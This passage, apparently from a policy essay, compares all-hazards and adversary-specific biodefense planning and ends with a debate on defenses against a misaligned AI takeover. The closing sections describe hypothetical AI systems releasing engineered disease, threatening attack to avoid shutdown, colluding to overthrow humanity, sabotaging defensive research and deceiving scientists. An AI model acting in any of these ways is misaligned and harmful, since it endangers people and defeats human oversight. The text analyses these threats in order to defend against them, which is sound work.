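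Some agencies still plan for natural disease and weapons together. The U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* with the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, covers treatments, tests and protective equipment for pandemic influenza, emerging diseases and biological weapons. Lawmakers objected that it would move medical research money into military programs, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*. Joint programs carry this risk even when the science overlaps, because the stronger partner may choose what to study.

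### Preparations that are useful without an attack

Shared preparations also have a political advantage. A defense that works only against attackers looks like a waste of money in every year without an attack, and anyone who wants to keep it has to persuade a legislature that somebody intends to strike. A disease laboratory is easier to justify. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs $2 million a year and prevents $3 million worth of harm from ordinary outbreaks. It would be worth having even if the chance of an attack were zero, so the planner doesn't have to estimate anyone's intent, and any protection it gives against an attacker comes at no extra cost.

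Regular use also keeps staff in practice. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought that health agencies' ability to respond to a disaster depends partly on their everyday work. It also noted that ordinary outbreaks seldom reach the scale of a disaster, so they provide limited practice. A team that traces thirty measles contacts every spring knows the method but may still be unable to trace thirty thousand.

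Useful preparations can still lose their funding. In September 2025, FEMA shut down the division that helped the public prepare for snow, floods and hurricanes, which come every year. It did so to save money, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026) reported. Federal spending on biosecurity peaked in 2024 and then fell slightly, according to an analysis cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The White House also removed the entire staff of its pandemic office, then revived the office in 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. Natural outbreaks bring back money and attention, but often only after people have started dying.

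According to an article reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026), every administration since 1996 has published a plan against biological threats, but Congress has never fully funded one and no administration has fully carried one out.

Some advocates have therefore reversed the argument. At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a matter of national security rather than optional health spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The executives' companies would presumably sell some of the products governments would buy, but the appeal also suggests that usefulness in ordinary outbreaks had not been enough to protect preparedness budgets.

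### The Israeli hospital study

Adini and colleagues examined whether hospitals that are ready for one kind of emergency are also ready for others. They scored 24 general hospitals in Israel on their readiness for three kinds of emergency, using a checklist whose items 229 experts had helped choose and weight. Sixteen evaluators read each hospital's written procedures and then visited it. The scores ranged from 32 to 100.

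The researchers then compared how the hospitals ranked on readiness for each kind of emergency. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. Readiness for mass casualties had a correlation of 0.55 with readiness for chemical events and 0.54 with readiness for biological ones. The correlation between chemical and biological readiness was 0.46. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the variation in ranks that two rankings have in common, which is between about 21 and 30 percent. Hospitals that ranked higher for one kind of emergency therefore tended to rank higher for the others, but most of the variation was specific to each kind.

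Training carried over best from one kind of emergency to another. Hospitals with better drills for one kind tended to be readier for the other two, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.57. Equipment carried over less, and good equipment for chemical events correlated only with readiness for chemical events. Oddly, written procedures for biological events correlated with readiness for all three kinds, but procedures for mass casualties did not correlate even with readiness for mass casualties.

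Adini and colleagues advised policymakers to discourage separate plans for each type of emergency, but their evidence does not support advice that strong. As they acknowledged, strong leadership might make a hospital good at everything, in which case better drills for bombings would not improve its handling of epidemics. All the hospitals also worked under the same all-hazards policy, so the study had no comparison group with separate plans. And if each score counted the 239 shared items, the scores would automatically be somewhat correlated, because doing well on a shared item would raise all three.

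The study is also limited for biosecurity because its category of biological events included both pandemics and bioterrorism. This grouping presupposes that hospitals prepare for the two in the same way, so the study could not test whether they do.

Other evidence is thin. *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, a commentary published with the study, called the evidence for much of health preparedness "scant" and noted how hard it is to show that plans and procedures save lives. A later Israeli study, *Maintaining Preparedness to Severe Though Infrequent Threats*, found that hospital staff knew a lot about handling chemical emergencies they rarely saw. The researchers thought that basing the chemical plan on the general plan for mass casualties had helped, but they also credited checklists and information sheets in the emergency departments.

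### Terrorism and Hurricane Katrina

After September 2001 the United States returned to planning mainly for one threat, this time terrorism. FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and its director no longer reported directly to the president. Haddow wrote that most of the money for emergency planning went to preparing for terrorism, much as it had gone to preparing for nuclear attack in the 1980s. FEMA's programs for natural hazards lost much of their funding, and the government ended Project Impact, which had helped places such as Tulsa, Oklahoma, reduce flood damage.

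Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. The federal response was slow, and FEMA's director, Michael Brown, later admitted that he had little or no experience of emergency management when he took the job.

Supporters of all-hazards planning can blame the failed response to Katrina on the shift in focus to terrorism. But if common functions serve in any emergency, the money spent preparing for terrorism should have improved the response to a hurricane. Perhaps much of it bought things that were useful only against terrorists, or perhaps skills and equipment carry over less than supporters believe. The response to Katrina doesn't show which explanation is right, because FEMA's budget, its place in the government and its leadership had all changed within a few years, and an inexperienced director would probably have done badly with any plan.

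### COVID-19 and the limits of emergency management

The federal government managed COVID-19 partly as a conventional disaster, with a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law. *Global Pandemics are Extinction-level Events*, an article on the US response, argues that this was a mistake. The article uses "extinction-level" to mean a disaster too big for FEMA's five-step scale. The title exaggerates, since COVID-19 never threatened to wipe out humanity.

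Emergency managers normally rely on outside help. A county that runs short of ambulances asks the state, and a state that runs short asks its neighbors or Washington. In 2020 every state needed the same supplies at once, and some competed for them. Response and recovery, which usually happen in sequence, also overlapped, because a town could be recovering from one COVID-19 variant while the next was arriving.

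Other functions failed as well. FEMA could support the governors but not command them, and many states limited the information they shared with the federal government. The country had pandemic plans, but most places did not follow them. Detection was also weak. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in the country's biological monitoring.

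These objections are serious when applied to leaving a pandemic to emergency managers, but less serious when applied to shared preparation. The article's full title says only that emergency management should not coordinate pandemics "solely", and the article proposes a national command involving the whole government. That command would still need warning systems, supplies and hospital beds. Separate plans for natural and deliberate outbreaks would not have solved the problems of 2020 either, since a contagious weapon could also leave every state short of supplies at once.

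The dispute over where the virus came from is another argument for shared preparation. The Trump administration believes that it escaped from a Chinese laboratory, while many scientists think it came from animals. Doctors could treat patients and companies could develop vaccines without waiting for an answer, and more than six years later there is still no agreement.

The objection weakens the claim that shared preparations are cheap. States save money by counting on each other's ambulances and ventilators, which works for hurricanes because only a few states are hit at a time. A pandemic can hit every state at once, so each needs larger stockpiles and more spare beds of its own. These are hard to justify in ordinary years because they mostly sit unused.

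## The case for fitting the defense to a particular adversary

A country that keeps spare hospital beds for a pandemic has to decide how many. Planners who know their enemy can base the number on what that enemy has, but those who prepare for anyone can always imagine a worse attack. Critics of capability-based planning therefore think that a defender who won't name an adversary never knows when to stop spending and gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

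### How much is enough

During the Cold War, American planners expected Soviet tanks to attack through the Fulda Gap, a lowland route into West Germany. From the size of that attack they could calculate how many troops and how much equipment had to reach Germany, and in how many days. When the Soviet Union collapsed, they lost the basis for this calculation. Treverton, Patterson and Wachendorf (2017), in *Defense Planning for Threats, Not Capabilities*, wrote that the Pentagon then had little means of deciding how much was enough, or of justifying its answer to Congress. They did not think capability-based planning solved the problem, because uncertainty "will admit almost anything, dispose of almost nothing."

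Planning against named opponents can also save money. The Heritage Foundation's *Building the Right Military for a New Era* recounts how the United States, at the height of the Cold War, planned to fight the Soviet Union, China and one smaller country at the same time, a standard known as two and a half wars. After China fell out with the Soviet Union and President Richard Nixon opened relations with China, his administration planned for one and a half. The reason was China's changed relations with other countries rather than any change in its army, so a planner who looked only at capability would have kept paying to prepare for the second war.

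The Pentagon is still arguing about how many major wars to prepare for. *The Next National Defense Strategy*, an article from the Army War College's press, criticizes proposals to return to a two-war standard when the national debt has reached $36 trillion.

Johnson (2022), in *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part I*, gives the example of a missile with a range of a thousand miles. From NATO territory it could hit Moscow, which might alarm the Russians enough to escalate a conflict. From Guam it could not reach China. Planners who know both opponents might order two types of missile with different ranges and calculate how many of each they need. Without a particular opponent in mind, Johnson writes, they can only ask for longer range and more weapons. He thinks capability-based planning was unavoidable in the 1990s, when the United States had no strong rival, but stopped making sense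 once China and Russia were known threats.

Treverton and his co-authors also worried about incentives. When nobody has to name an enemy, each branch of the armed forces can justify the weapons it has always wanted, and legislators are reluctant to pay for a capability against an unspecified danger. The Pentagon bought mine-resistant vehicles quickly and in large numbers once mines were clearly a threat to its troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. This example shows only that a visible threat gets money faster, and a threat is often most visible after it has killed people.

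Paul Davis, the RAND researcher whose work Goss drew on, knew about the problem. His monograph on the method, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, has a section headed "Yes, But How Much Is Enough?" Treverton and colleagues quote him as saying that nobody seriously wanted to spend nearly $400 billion a year insuring against an "abstract possibility". Officials can use Davis's method to see what each level of protection costs, but not to decide which attacks are worth paying to stop.

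### Planning against a real opponent

Colonel Michael Pietrucha made a harsher case in a 2015 essay for USNI News, the US Naval Institute's news service. He called capability-based planning an "intellectually lazy" way to buy weapons. He argued that an imaginary enemy has no territory, allies, aims or preferred way of fighting, so planners can only compare its weapons with their own.

Pietrucha preferred the approach behind AirLand Battle, a doctrine the US Army unveiled in 1981 for fighting Soviet forces in Central Europe. The Army knew where the war would take place, and it had studied the terrain and the Soviet army's equipment, doctrine and supply system in detail.

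He used a short-range stealth fighter to show why the opponent matters. In Europe in 1990 it could have been an excellent weapon because NATO had plenty of airfields, many hardened against attack. In a war with China, distances are so great that range and payload matter far more than stealth. Only Okinawa would be a workable base for short-range fighters, and Chinese missiles could destroy it. The same aircraft could therefore be a good purchase against one opponent but a poor one against another with similar weapons.

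Knowing the opponent also reveals weaknesses unrelated to its weapons. Pietrucha described China as effectively an island that depends on imports, and Russia as a land power that had neglected its regular forces for two decades. He thought grouping them in a category such as "near peer" hid the differences a strategy should exploit.

He also argued that better technology does not deter anyone by itself. An opponent must believe that it would gain nothing by attacking and that the United States has the will and the means to resist. As evidence, he listed adversaries who had not been deterred since 2001, including al-Qaeda, Russia in Ukraine and China in the South China Sea. This is weak evidence against capability-based planning, because deterred attacks usually leave no trace and al-Qaeda had struck New York and Washington before the Pentagon issued the new policy.

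Much of Pietrucha's argument is about defeating an enemy, which is not a health department's job. His argument applies better to police and intelligence agencies, which try to stop an attack before anyone falls ill and need to know how a particular group recruits, trains and buys equipment.

### How different the two methods are

In 2017 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *Bad Idea*, a reply to Pietrucha and other critics. *Bad Idea* calls the dispute a "largely false debate" because both kinds of planners assess threats and differ only in how many they consider. In the 1990s the Pentagon based its plans mainly on two wars, a North Korean invasion of South Korea and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Davis and others wanted it to consider more. Later events supported them, since American forces spent much of the following years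 fighting insurgents, and the United States invaded Iraq instead of repelling an Iraqi attack.

Troxell, an Army colonel who defended the two-war standard after the Cold War, also called the choice a false dichotomy. He wanted to combine the methods, as Goss did for homeland security.

This reply saves capability-based planning but weakens its main attraction, which was that planners would not have to guess what anyone wanted. If every list of possible attacks already reflects somebody's opinion about likely attackers, as Goss's limit on missile attacks did, planners are still guessing but may not notice. Critics like Pietrucha could fairly say that planners would do better to name the adversary openly, so that others can challenge the choice.

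However, planners who name adversaries often name the wrong ones. *Threats or Capabilities?*, a 2009 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recalls that when Dick Cheney and senators discussed possible wars at his confirmation hearing as defense secretary in March 1989, nobody mentioned Iraq, which invaded Kuwait the next year. The editorial blames threat-based planning for a series of such surprises, but two of its examples, the Iraqi insurgency and the Taliban's revival, came after the Pentagon had changed its method in 2001, so planners using the new method also failed to foresee wars.

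Both sides also cite the 1991 victory over Iraq as evidence. The magazine attributes it partly to the F-117 stealth fighter, which it describes as a broadly useful capability from an earlier administration. Pietrucha attributes it to AirLand Battle and cites the F-117 as a weapon suited to a European battlefield. If he is right, a force designed for one strong opponent defeated a weaker one that nobody had planned for. Designing for a particular enemy can also prepare a country for others, especially if they are weaker and fight in a similar way.

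Fitzsimmons (2018) explains in *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy* why neither method settles how much to spend. Planners disagree about how likely a war has to be before they should prepare for it, and about how likely any particular war is. He calls their answers "entirely subjective and unverifiable". Planners also have to choose between studying a few possible wars in detail and many superficially, and he thinks the Pentagon tends to favor detail.

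In 2002 the Pentagon began to build a wider set of scenarios, partly because it had based its requirements mostly on possible wars with Iraq and North Korea. Fitzsimmons concluded in a 2019 monograph for the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute that the scenarios helped staff develop individual weapons programs but influenced strategy and the size of the forces less than intended. He found no mention of the process in the memoirs of defense secretaries Donald Rumsfeld, Robert Gates and Leon Panetta.

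His findings suggest that considering more threats won't by itself tell leaders what to buy, but they don't show that leaders would choose better by concentrating on one enemy. Gates moved the Pentagon back toward named threats, but he also liked to say of its predictions since Vietnam about the next war that "we have never once gotten it right."

### Worst cases in bioterrorism

Biodefense has had a similar dispute, with even less information about the attackers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), American assessments had usually concentrated on vulnerabilities, technology and the harm an attack could do, with little attention to what real adversaries could do or were likely to do. An early example was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 1999 list, which sorted possible weapons agents into three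 categories.

The Center, an arms control group in Washington, accepted that this was partly necessary, since intelligence was scarce and a possible catastrophe deserved some precautions. It objected that planners who look only at technology and worst cases can lose touch with reality. The Department of Homeland Security's new risk assessment might help officials decide how to respond to an attack, but the Center thought it did not show how worried they should be about bioterrorism compared with other terrorism or natural disease.

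An attack that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 lives a year if its annual chance of happening is 1 in 100, but only 10 if the chance is 1 in 100,000. A worst-case assessment gives the same figure, a million deaths, in both cases. Yet the first danger would justify a large program of its own, while the second might justify only measures that are also useful against natural disease.

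The Center overstated one part of its complaint. Okutani (2007) reports in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* that the department's 2006 assessment did use intelligence about terrorists, and that analysts also ran it without that intelligence, as if terrorists could obtain every agent. Comparing the two results would show how much the ranking of dangers depended on knowledge of the attackers, but outsiders could not compare them because the government classified the assessment.

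In *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), Lin explained that worst-case thinking results partly from how analysts work. Lin was writing about computer attacks, where, as in biology, an outsider can learn little by counting weapons. Many analysts feel obliged to tell leaders the worst that could happen. They also have a reason to sound surer than they are, because leaders tend to find very uncertain assessments useless. Without hard information, nobody can show that a dire prediction is wrong.

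Lin also described a bias in how analysts compare the two sides. When they consider only an adversary's weapons and not its skill, they assume that it makes no mistakes. They know their own side's defenses better and expect them to perform about as well as usual. They therefore conclude that the attacker would beat a defender of equal strength.

If an attack has five stages and a group has an even chance of completing each, its chance of completing all five is 1 in 32. An analyst who assumes that the group never fails overestimates its chance of success by a factor of 32, even if everyone agrees about what it wants. Part of the overestimate comes from measuring capability badly, and planners could correct that part without learning anyone's motive.

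Assessing intent as well might not help, because Lin found that analysts who lack information assume the worst about intent as well as capability. In one example he gave, better information about capability was enough. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown how many missiles the Soviet Union really had, and that the United States had been building things it didn't need.

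Some adversaries may be as hostile as analysts fear, so Lin did not conclude that leaders should dismiss worst-case assessments. He advised leaders who think the worst outcomes are likely to spend relatively more on recovering from an attack and operating without what it destroys, and relatively less on keeping the attacker out. In biosecurity, that would favor spare hospital capacity over measures against a particular group.

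### When defensive research looks like a weapons program

Worst-case assumptions can also frighten other countries. Research into what an attacker could do with a disease can look like preparation for an attack, which creates the security dilemma Glaser described. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but allows work for protective purposes. Whether some projects are legal therefore depends on the state's purpose, which its rivals cannot easily check.

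Okutani traces the problem to the Second World War. In 1942 a committee of scientists advising the US government concluded that biological warfare was feasible and even probable. From then on, planners stopped asking how likely an attack was and concentrated on what it could do. They had little intelligence about enemy programs, so they assumed that Germany and Japan had already done whatever American and British scientists were discovering was possible. According to one estimate, it was safe to assume that the Germans were further ahead.

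Germany had no such program, and Japan's differed from the one the Americans had imagined. By the end of the war the United States had spent more than $44 million, and the American and British programs were larger and more sophisticated than their enemies' programs.

Okutani concludes that uncertainty leads to overreaction, and that planning against potential capabilities can exaggerate a threat. But the case does not show that naming an adversary would have prevented this, because the planners of 1942 already knew who their enemies were and had no doubt that they were hostile. They lacked information about what those enemies were doing, and filled the gap with their own scientists' ideas.

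The program also moved away from protection. In 1949 another committee, again assuming that the country might be behind, mostly recommended better medical and civil defenses. The military decided to build biological weapons as a deterrent instead. By 1969 it had an arsenal but few usable medical defenses and no preparations to protect civilians.

Some defenses were developed without prior weapons research. During the Second World War, American and Canadian scientists produced a vaccine against rinderpest, a cattle disease, before anyone asked to study the virus as a weapon. It was the wartime program's only successful vaccine. After Nixon ended the weapons program in 1969, American military researchers did their defensive work openly and tested treatments with foreign colleagues. They worked with scientists in Argentina, where Argentine hemorrhagic fever occurs, to develop a vaccine against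 the disease.

Openness did not restrain the Soviet Union, which began a large expansion of its own secret program soon after the treaty was signed. In Glaser's terms, a greedy state may exploit the openness that reassures an insecure one. A government deciding how much of its research to reveal therefore has a reason to consider its rivals' motives.

The dispute returned in 2004, when the Department of Homeland Security planned a center to study how attackers might produce, modify and spread disease agents. The department originally intended to keep all the work secret. Critics feared that the center might breach the treaty, or that other countries would copy it. The department set up a group to check whether projects complied with the treaty, and by July 2007 the group had reviewed hundreds. But the reviewers worked for the same department, and people outside the government learned little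 about what the group had approved.

Okutani worried that American scientists would assume others saw the same possibilities they did, and would create dangers that nobody else had thought of. The wartime program makes this fear reasonable, although critics of the new center mostly warned about what other countries might do rather than reporting what they had done. If every country plans against capabilities alone, a foreign planner who assumes the worst about American intentions has to count the center as part of a weapons program, whatever officials in Washington say about its purpose.

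### Nabi's case against unified biodefense

The newest argument for a separate defense against attackers is about AI. In *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026), Junaid Nabi, a physician who writes on health and security policy, accepts that it once made sense to prepare for natural and deliberate outbreaks together, because natural and weaponized diseases had similar evolutionary limits. He thinks this stopped being true once AI tools could help design proteins and genomes, and he sees the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy as an example of the old thinking.

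He first objects to how the United States looks for outbreaks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyzes samples from patients to find new variants of known diseases, which he says costs more than $500 million. He argues that this system could not recognize a designed organism unlike anything known, so the government should also watch for suspicious DNA orders and unusual purchases of laboratory equipment.

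Nabi similarly argues that planners who stockpile vaccines and drugs assume nobody has designed a disease to resist them. He also says the 2022 strategy does not discuss how to find out who is responsible for an attack, though it acknowledges weapons programs in four countries.

He supports his case with a 2025 study in *Science* of the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. Researchers used AI to redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins, and some of the software missed every redesigned version of certain proteins. After an update, detection rose to 97 percent. The study is good evidence that defenders have to keep improving their software, but it is much less relevant to monitoring for pandemics, because toxins do not spread from person to person.

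Nabi also cites a March 2025 National Academies report, which found that the design tools of the time could not create a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. AI has improved greatly since then, so planners should not count on that limit lasting.

His budget argument is weaker. By his account, the government spent about $20 billion on pandemic preparedness in fiscal 2024, while it later proposed a 35 percent cut for the federal center that tests AI models for biological risks. He gives $735 million for a program that prepares for public health emergencies and calls it less than 3 percent of the total, but it is 3.7 percent. (He also dates a test of OpenAI's o3 model to December 2024, four months before the release date he gives for it.)

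These slips matter less than his inference from the figures. Nabi says that spending on pandemics crowds out defenses against attack. Yet he endorses a recommendation of at least $8 million to $10 million a year for the government's AI safety work, and $10 million is 0.05 percent of $20 billion. The government could pay for that without noticeably cutting pandemic preparedness. If it doesn't, the more likely reason is that nobody in charge considers the safety work a priority.

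Most of Nabi's argument is about new kinds of disease and would hold whatever the attacker's motive. A laboratory might design an organism for medical research and release it by accident, and the monitoring system would have the same trouble recognizing it. Natural variants of COVID-19 also became better at evading vaccines. A deliberate designer is more dangerous than nature because it can find out which drugs a country has stockpiled and choose a disease they don't treat. But the designer's motive doesn't change the defender's problem or the job of checking DNA orders.

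Motive matters more to Nabi's claims about budgets, because how much to spend on stopping attackers depends on how many capable people want to attack. He argues that a taboo against biological weapons still restrains states but not some other groups, though he does not estimate how many such groups there are or how likely they are to try. He mostly reasons from what AI makes possible to what the government should buy, as the assessments that the Center criticized in 2008 did. He is therefore closer to a capability planner than to Pietrucha, and his objection is to the idea that preparing for natural threats is enough.

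Supporters of shared preparation can accept many of Nabi's proposals, because an annex to the common plan could cover DNA orders and the testing of AI design tools. Nabi also complains that fifteen agencies share responsibility for biodefense and nobody coordinates their work, which supports more integration at least as much as it supports less.

But an annex needs its own money and someone responsible for it. Health agencies that deal with natural outbreaks every year may not give much of a shared budget to an attack that has never happened, and the supporters' answer does not resolve this part of Nabi's case. A separate budget, though, can come at the expense of preparations for natural hazards, as it did after 2001.

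## The case for biosecurity as protection against both people and misaligned AI

Nabi considers attacks by people who use AI as a tool. A misaligned AI might also attack people in pursuit of its own aims, and experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Some people who work on biosecurity think governments can act without settling the disagreement, because a defense that stops a disease released by a person should also stop the same disease released by an AI.

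### What the argument has to assume

Supporters usually state two premises:

- An AI trying to take control from humanity might well use a biological attack.
- Some defenses would weaken that attack whoever launched it.

They conclude that these defenses make an AI takeover less likely. That conclusion also needs two premises that they state less often:

- The AI would have no other method that served it equally well.
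- The defenses would exist, and would work, when the attack came.

If all of this is true, people who disagree about AI can support the same defenses. Let H be the harm a defense prevents from human attackers and natural disease, A the harm it would prevent if a misaligned AI attacked, and p the probability of such an attack. The expected benefit is

H + p × A

A skeptic who sets p at zero still gets H. Anyone who sets p higher gets more, as long as A isn't negative.

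The disagreement matters again when the money could go to something else, because someone who thinks p is high may prefer to spend it on making AI systems safe. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra put the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at roughly 20 to 30 percent from AI and 1 to 3 percent from biology. She still urged many generalists working on AI safety to switch to biosecurity, because fewer people work on it and the useful tasks are clearer. Her biological figure excludes attacks by misaligned AI. She thought biodefense would help against those too, but only modestly, because biological weapons are "just one path to AI takeover".

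Her figures give a rough idea of how much that extra help could matter. Suppose a program halves the biological risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, the risk of an AI takeover is 25 percent, and in some share of takeovers the AI could not have won without a biological attack. If that share is 8 percent and the program prevents half of those takeovers, it reduces takeover risk by one percentage point (0.25 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.01). The program would then do as much good against AI as against people. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share, and most of the critics below in effect argue that it is close to zero.

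### Why takeover stories include disease

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030 because people have become an obstacle to its expansion. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that extreme AI scenarios commonly rely on technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as engineered pathogens.

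Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity program at the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed why an AI might be more willing than a state to release a contagious disease in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. A state has a strong reason not to, because the disease may spread to its own people, whereas an AI cannot fall ill. Snyder-Beattie suggested that an AI might take a gamble no government would, using disease to severely weaken humanity and then rebuilding from what was left. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that an AI might only need to threaten an attack to stop people from shutting it down, though he admitted that this was speculative. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would also have a reason not to attack.

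One commenter on Cotra's post objected that there is little evidence of existential risk from biological causes. A weaker form of the argument can survive, because an attack that killed far fewer people could still leave governments unable to resist. But if disease can do less damage, an AI also gains less from using it.

The number of scenarios that mention disease is weak evidence, because the people who write them read one another's work and each has to choose one method from the many an AI might use.

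### Buterin's response to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* that a biological attack was much less certain to succeed than the AI 2027 scenario assumed. He accepted the scenario's superhuman AI for the sake of argument but questioned its ending. In the story, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029, yet a disease can still wipe out humanity a year later. He objected that the story gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they were.

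He listed defenses that would work whoever released an airborne disease, and guessed that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3 and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, they would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would shrink. Multiplying the factors assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them. But the measures may overlap, since clean air at the office doesn't reduce transmission from patients who stay at home after a positive test.

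Buterin thought a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with these defenses. But he argued that the defenses might prevent such a war, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose. It might not attack if the attack would probably fail, even in part. Snyder-Beattie made the same point about future AI systems and called it deterrence by denial.

This kind of deterrence depends on what the AI wants and what it expects to happen if it doesn't attack. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI may take significant risks if it knows its developers will soon replace it. A defender who counts on deterrence therefore has to consider motive again, although the filters would still clean the air if deterrence failed.

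Buterin set three conditions for success. First, local authorities, whether human or AI, have to run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. Second, the leading AI must be unable to disable everyone's defenses by hacking. Third, it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses. He was optimistic about defending against hacking, because developers could use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it. He also wanted people to have their own AI systems that would warn them when another system was trying to mislead them.

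All of this assumes that rival AI systems roughly keep up with the leader. Buterin reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings. He accepted that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore wanted AI capabilities spread widely, and he opposed the idea that a well-meaning American company should race to dominate. He called both his own arguments and *AI 2027* speculative.

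### Whether rivals would keep up

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save space. He also agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare for any particular plan, including a biological attack, and foil it.

But he did not expect such a rival to exist. In his scenario the first superintelligences are misaligned, and they could use their lead to arrange mergers or drive competitors out of business. Competitors probably could not overcome even a six-month lead. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by longer than that.

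Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months seemed manageable, because large-scale physical construction and an AI takeover would take years. But slow construction would also delay the defenders, who would have millions of buildings to refit. Davidson also saw Buterin's argument as a reason to be more hopeful about a world in which only one company learns to make its AI safe.

Having several competing AIs would not help if all of them were misaligned. Lukas Finnveden thought they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people in return for a larger share. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce that bargain, because the AI could betray them as soon as it no longer needed them.

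Buterin's case therefore depends on power staying divided among several AI systems, at least one of which works for people. His critics' argument requires a misaligned AI, or a group of them, to get far enough ahead to prevent that. The two sides mostly disagree about companies, governments and the speed of AI progress, so better knowledge of disease would not settle the dispute.

### Defenses built by the attacker's allies

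The defenders in Buterin's account rely on AI to invent and build much of their protection. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski disputed that these defenses would work when people needed them, because all the best AIs in *AI 2027* belong to one coalition. If a defense threatened their plans, those AIs could produce a poor version or not invent it at all. Hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

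Davidson thought people might catch an AI doing this. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defenses and ask human experts to make their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could retrain the AI. He doubted a company would go to this much trouble.

Kokotajlo replied that an AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop a takeover, and that people would then disagree about whether the gaps were suspicious. He compared this to OpenAI, which probably isn't pursuing the ten best ideas outside experts could offer for keeping AI companies accountable, yet the public doesn't conclude that the company is malicious. Finnveden answered that OpenAI would change if the government and most of civil society pressed it to. Kokotajlo conceded that an AI's position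 would be different if everyone at its company supported defensive work and distrusted the AI.

Davidson's test works best for defenses that people already understand. Experts would notice if an AI left out better ventilation, but not if it left out an invention that people hadn't thought of. This is a reason to build simple protections early. A mask already in a warehouse contains no software for an AI to corrupt, while an automated vaccine factory might depend on AI for every step.

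Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would be disastrous, commented before reading Buterin's essay that he doubted anyone would build the defenses in time. He pointed out that COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest massively in defenses. The history of American biodefense budgets partly supports him. But his objection is about political will, and governments could prove him wrong by starting now.

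### Raising the takeover threshold

In its blog post *Building global resilience to AI risks*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the aim of such defenses as raising the "takeover threshold", the point at which an AI becomes capable enough to disempower humanity. It suggests closing the gaps in pandemic defenses that an AI might exploit, developing better ways to shut AI systems down, keeping those systems away from nuclear weapons, and training important officials to resist bribery and blackmail. The charity calls this approach "threat-agnostic" because many of the measures would also help in other disasters.

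An AI may have several routes to power, however, and it needs only one. If each route requires a certain level of capability, the threshold for takeover (T) is the lowest of those levels:

T = min(T_disease, T_hacking, T_persuasion, …)

Suppose, on an invented scale, that an AI needs a capability of 50 to win by disease, 60 by hacking and 80 by persuasion. The threshold for winning is then 50, the lowest of the three. If better biodefense raises the figure for disease to 90, the threshold rises only to 60, because hacking is now the easiest route. If hacking had required only 40, the same biodefense would not have raised the threshold at all.

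One objection is that blocking one route only shifts the attack to another. This objection is weaker if a takeover requires several things at once. An AI that needed to both release a disease and disable communications would fail if defenders stopped either. Blocking one route would also still protect against human attackers, who may know how to carry out only one kind of attack.

Demski went further, arguing that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan people can devise. In the formula, the route with the lowest figure may already be one that defenders don't know about, so they cannot raise its figure.

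Wiblin (2026) put a similar objection to Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organization. Many people who worry about misaligned AI consider its success "overdetermined", meaning that it would have so many ways to win that blocking a few would make no difference. Moulange replied that even a superintelligence would need a laboratory, equipment and people able to use it. It might have to deceive scientists into helping, much as the Soviet weapons program employed researchers who believed they were working on vaccines. An AI working inside a drug company might have better access to laboratories and staff, but people would still decide how much unsupervised laboratory work to allow it.

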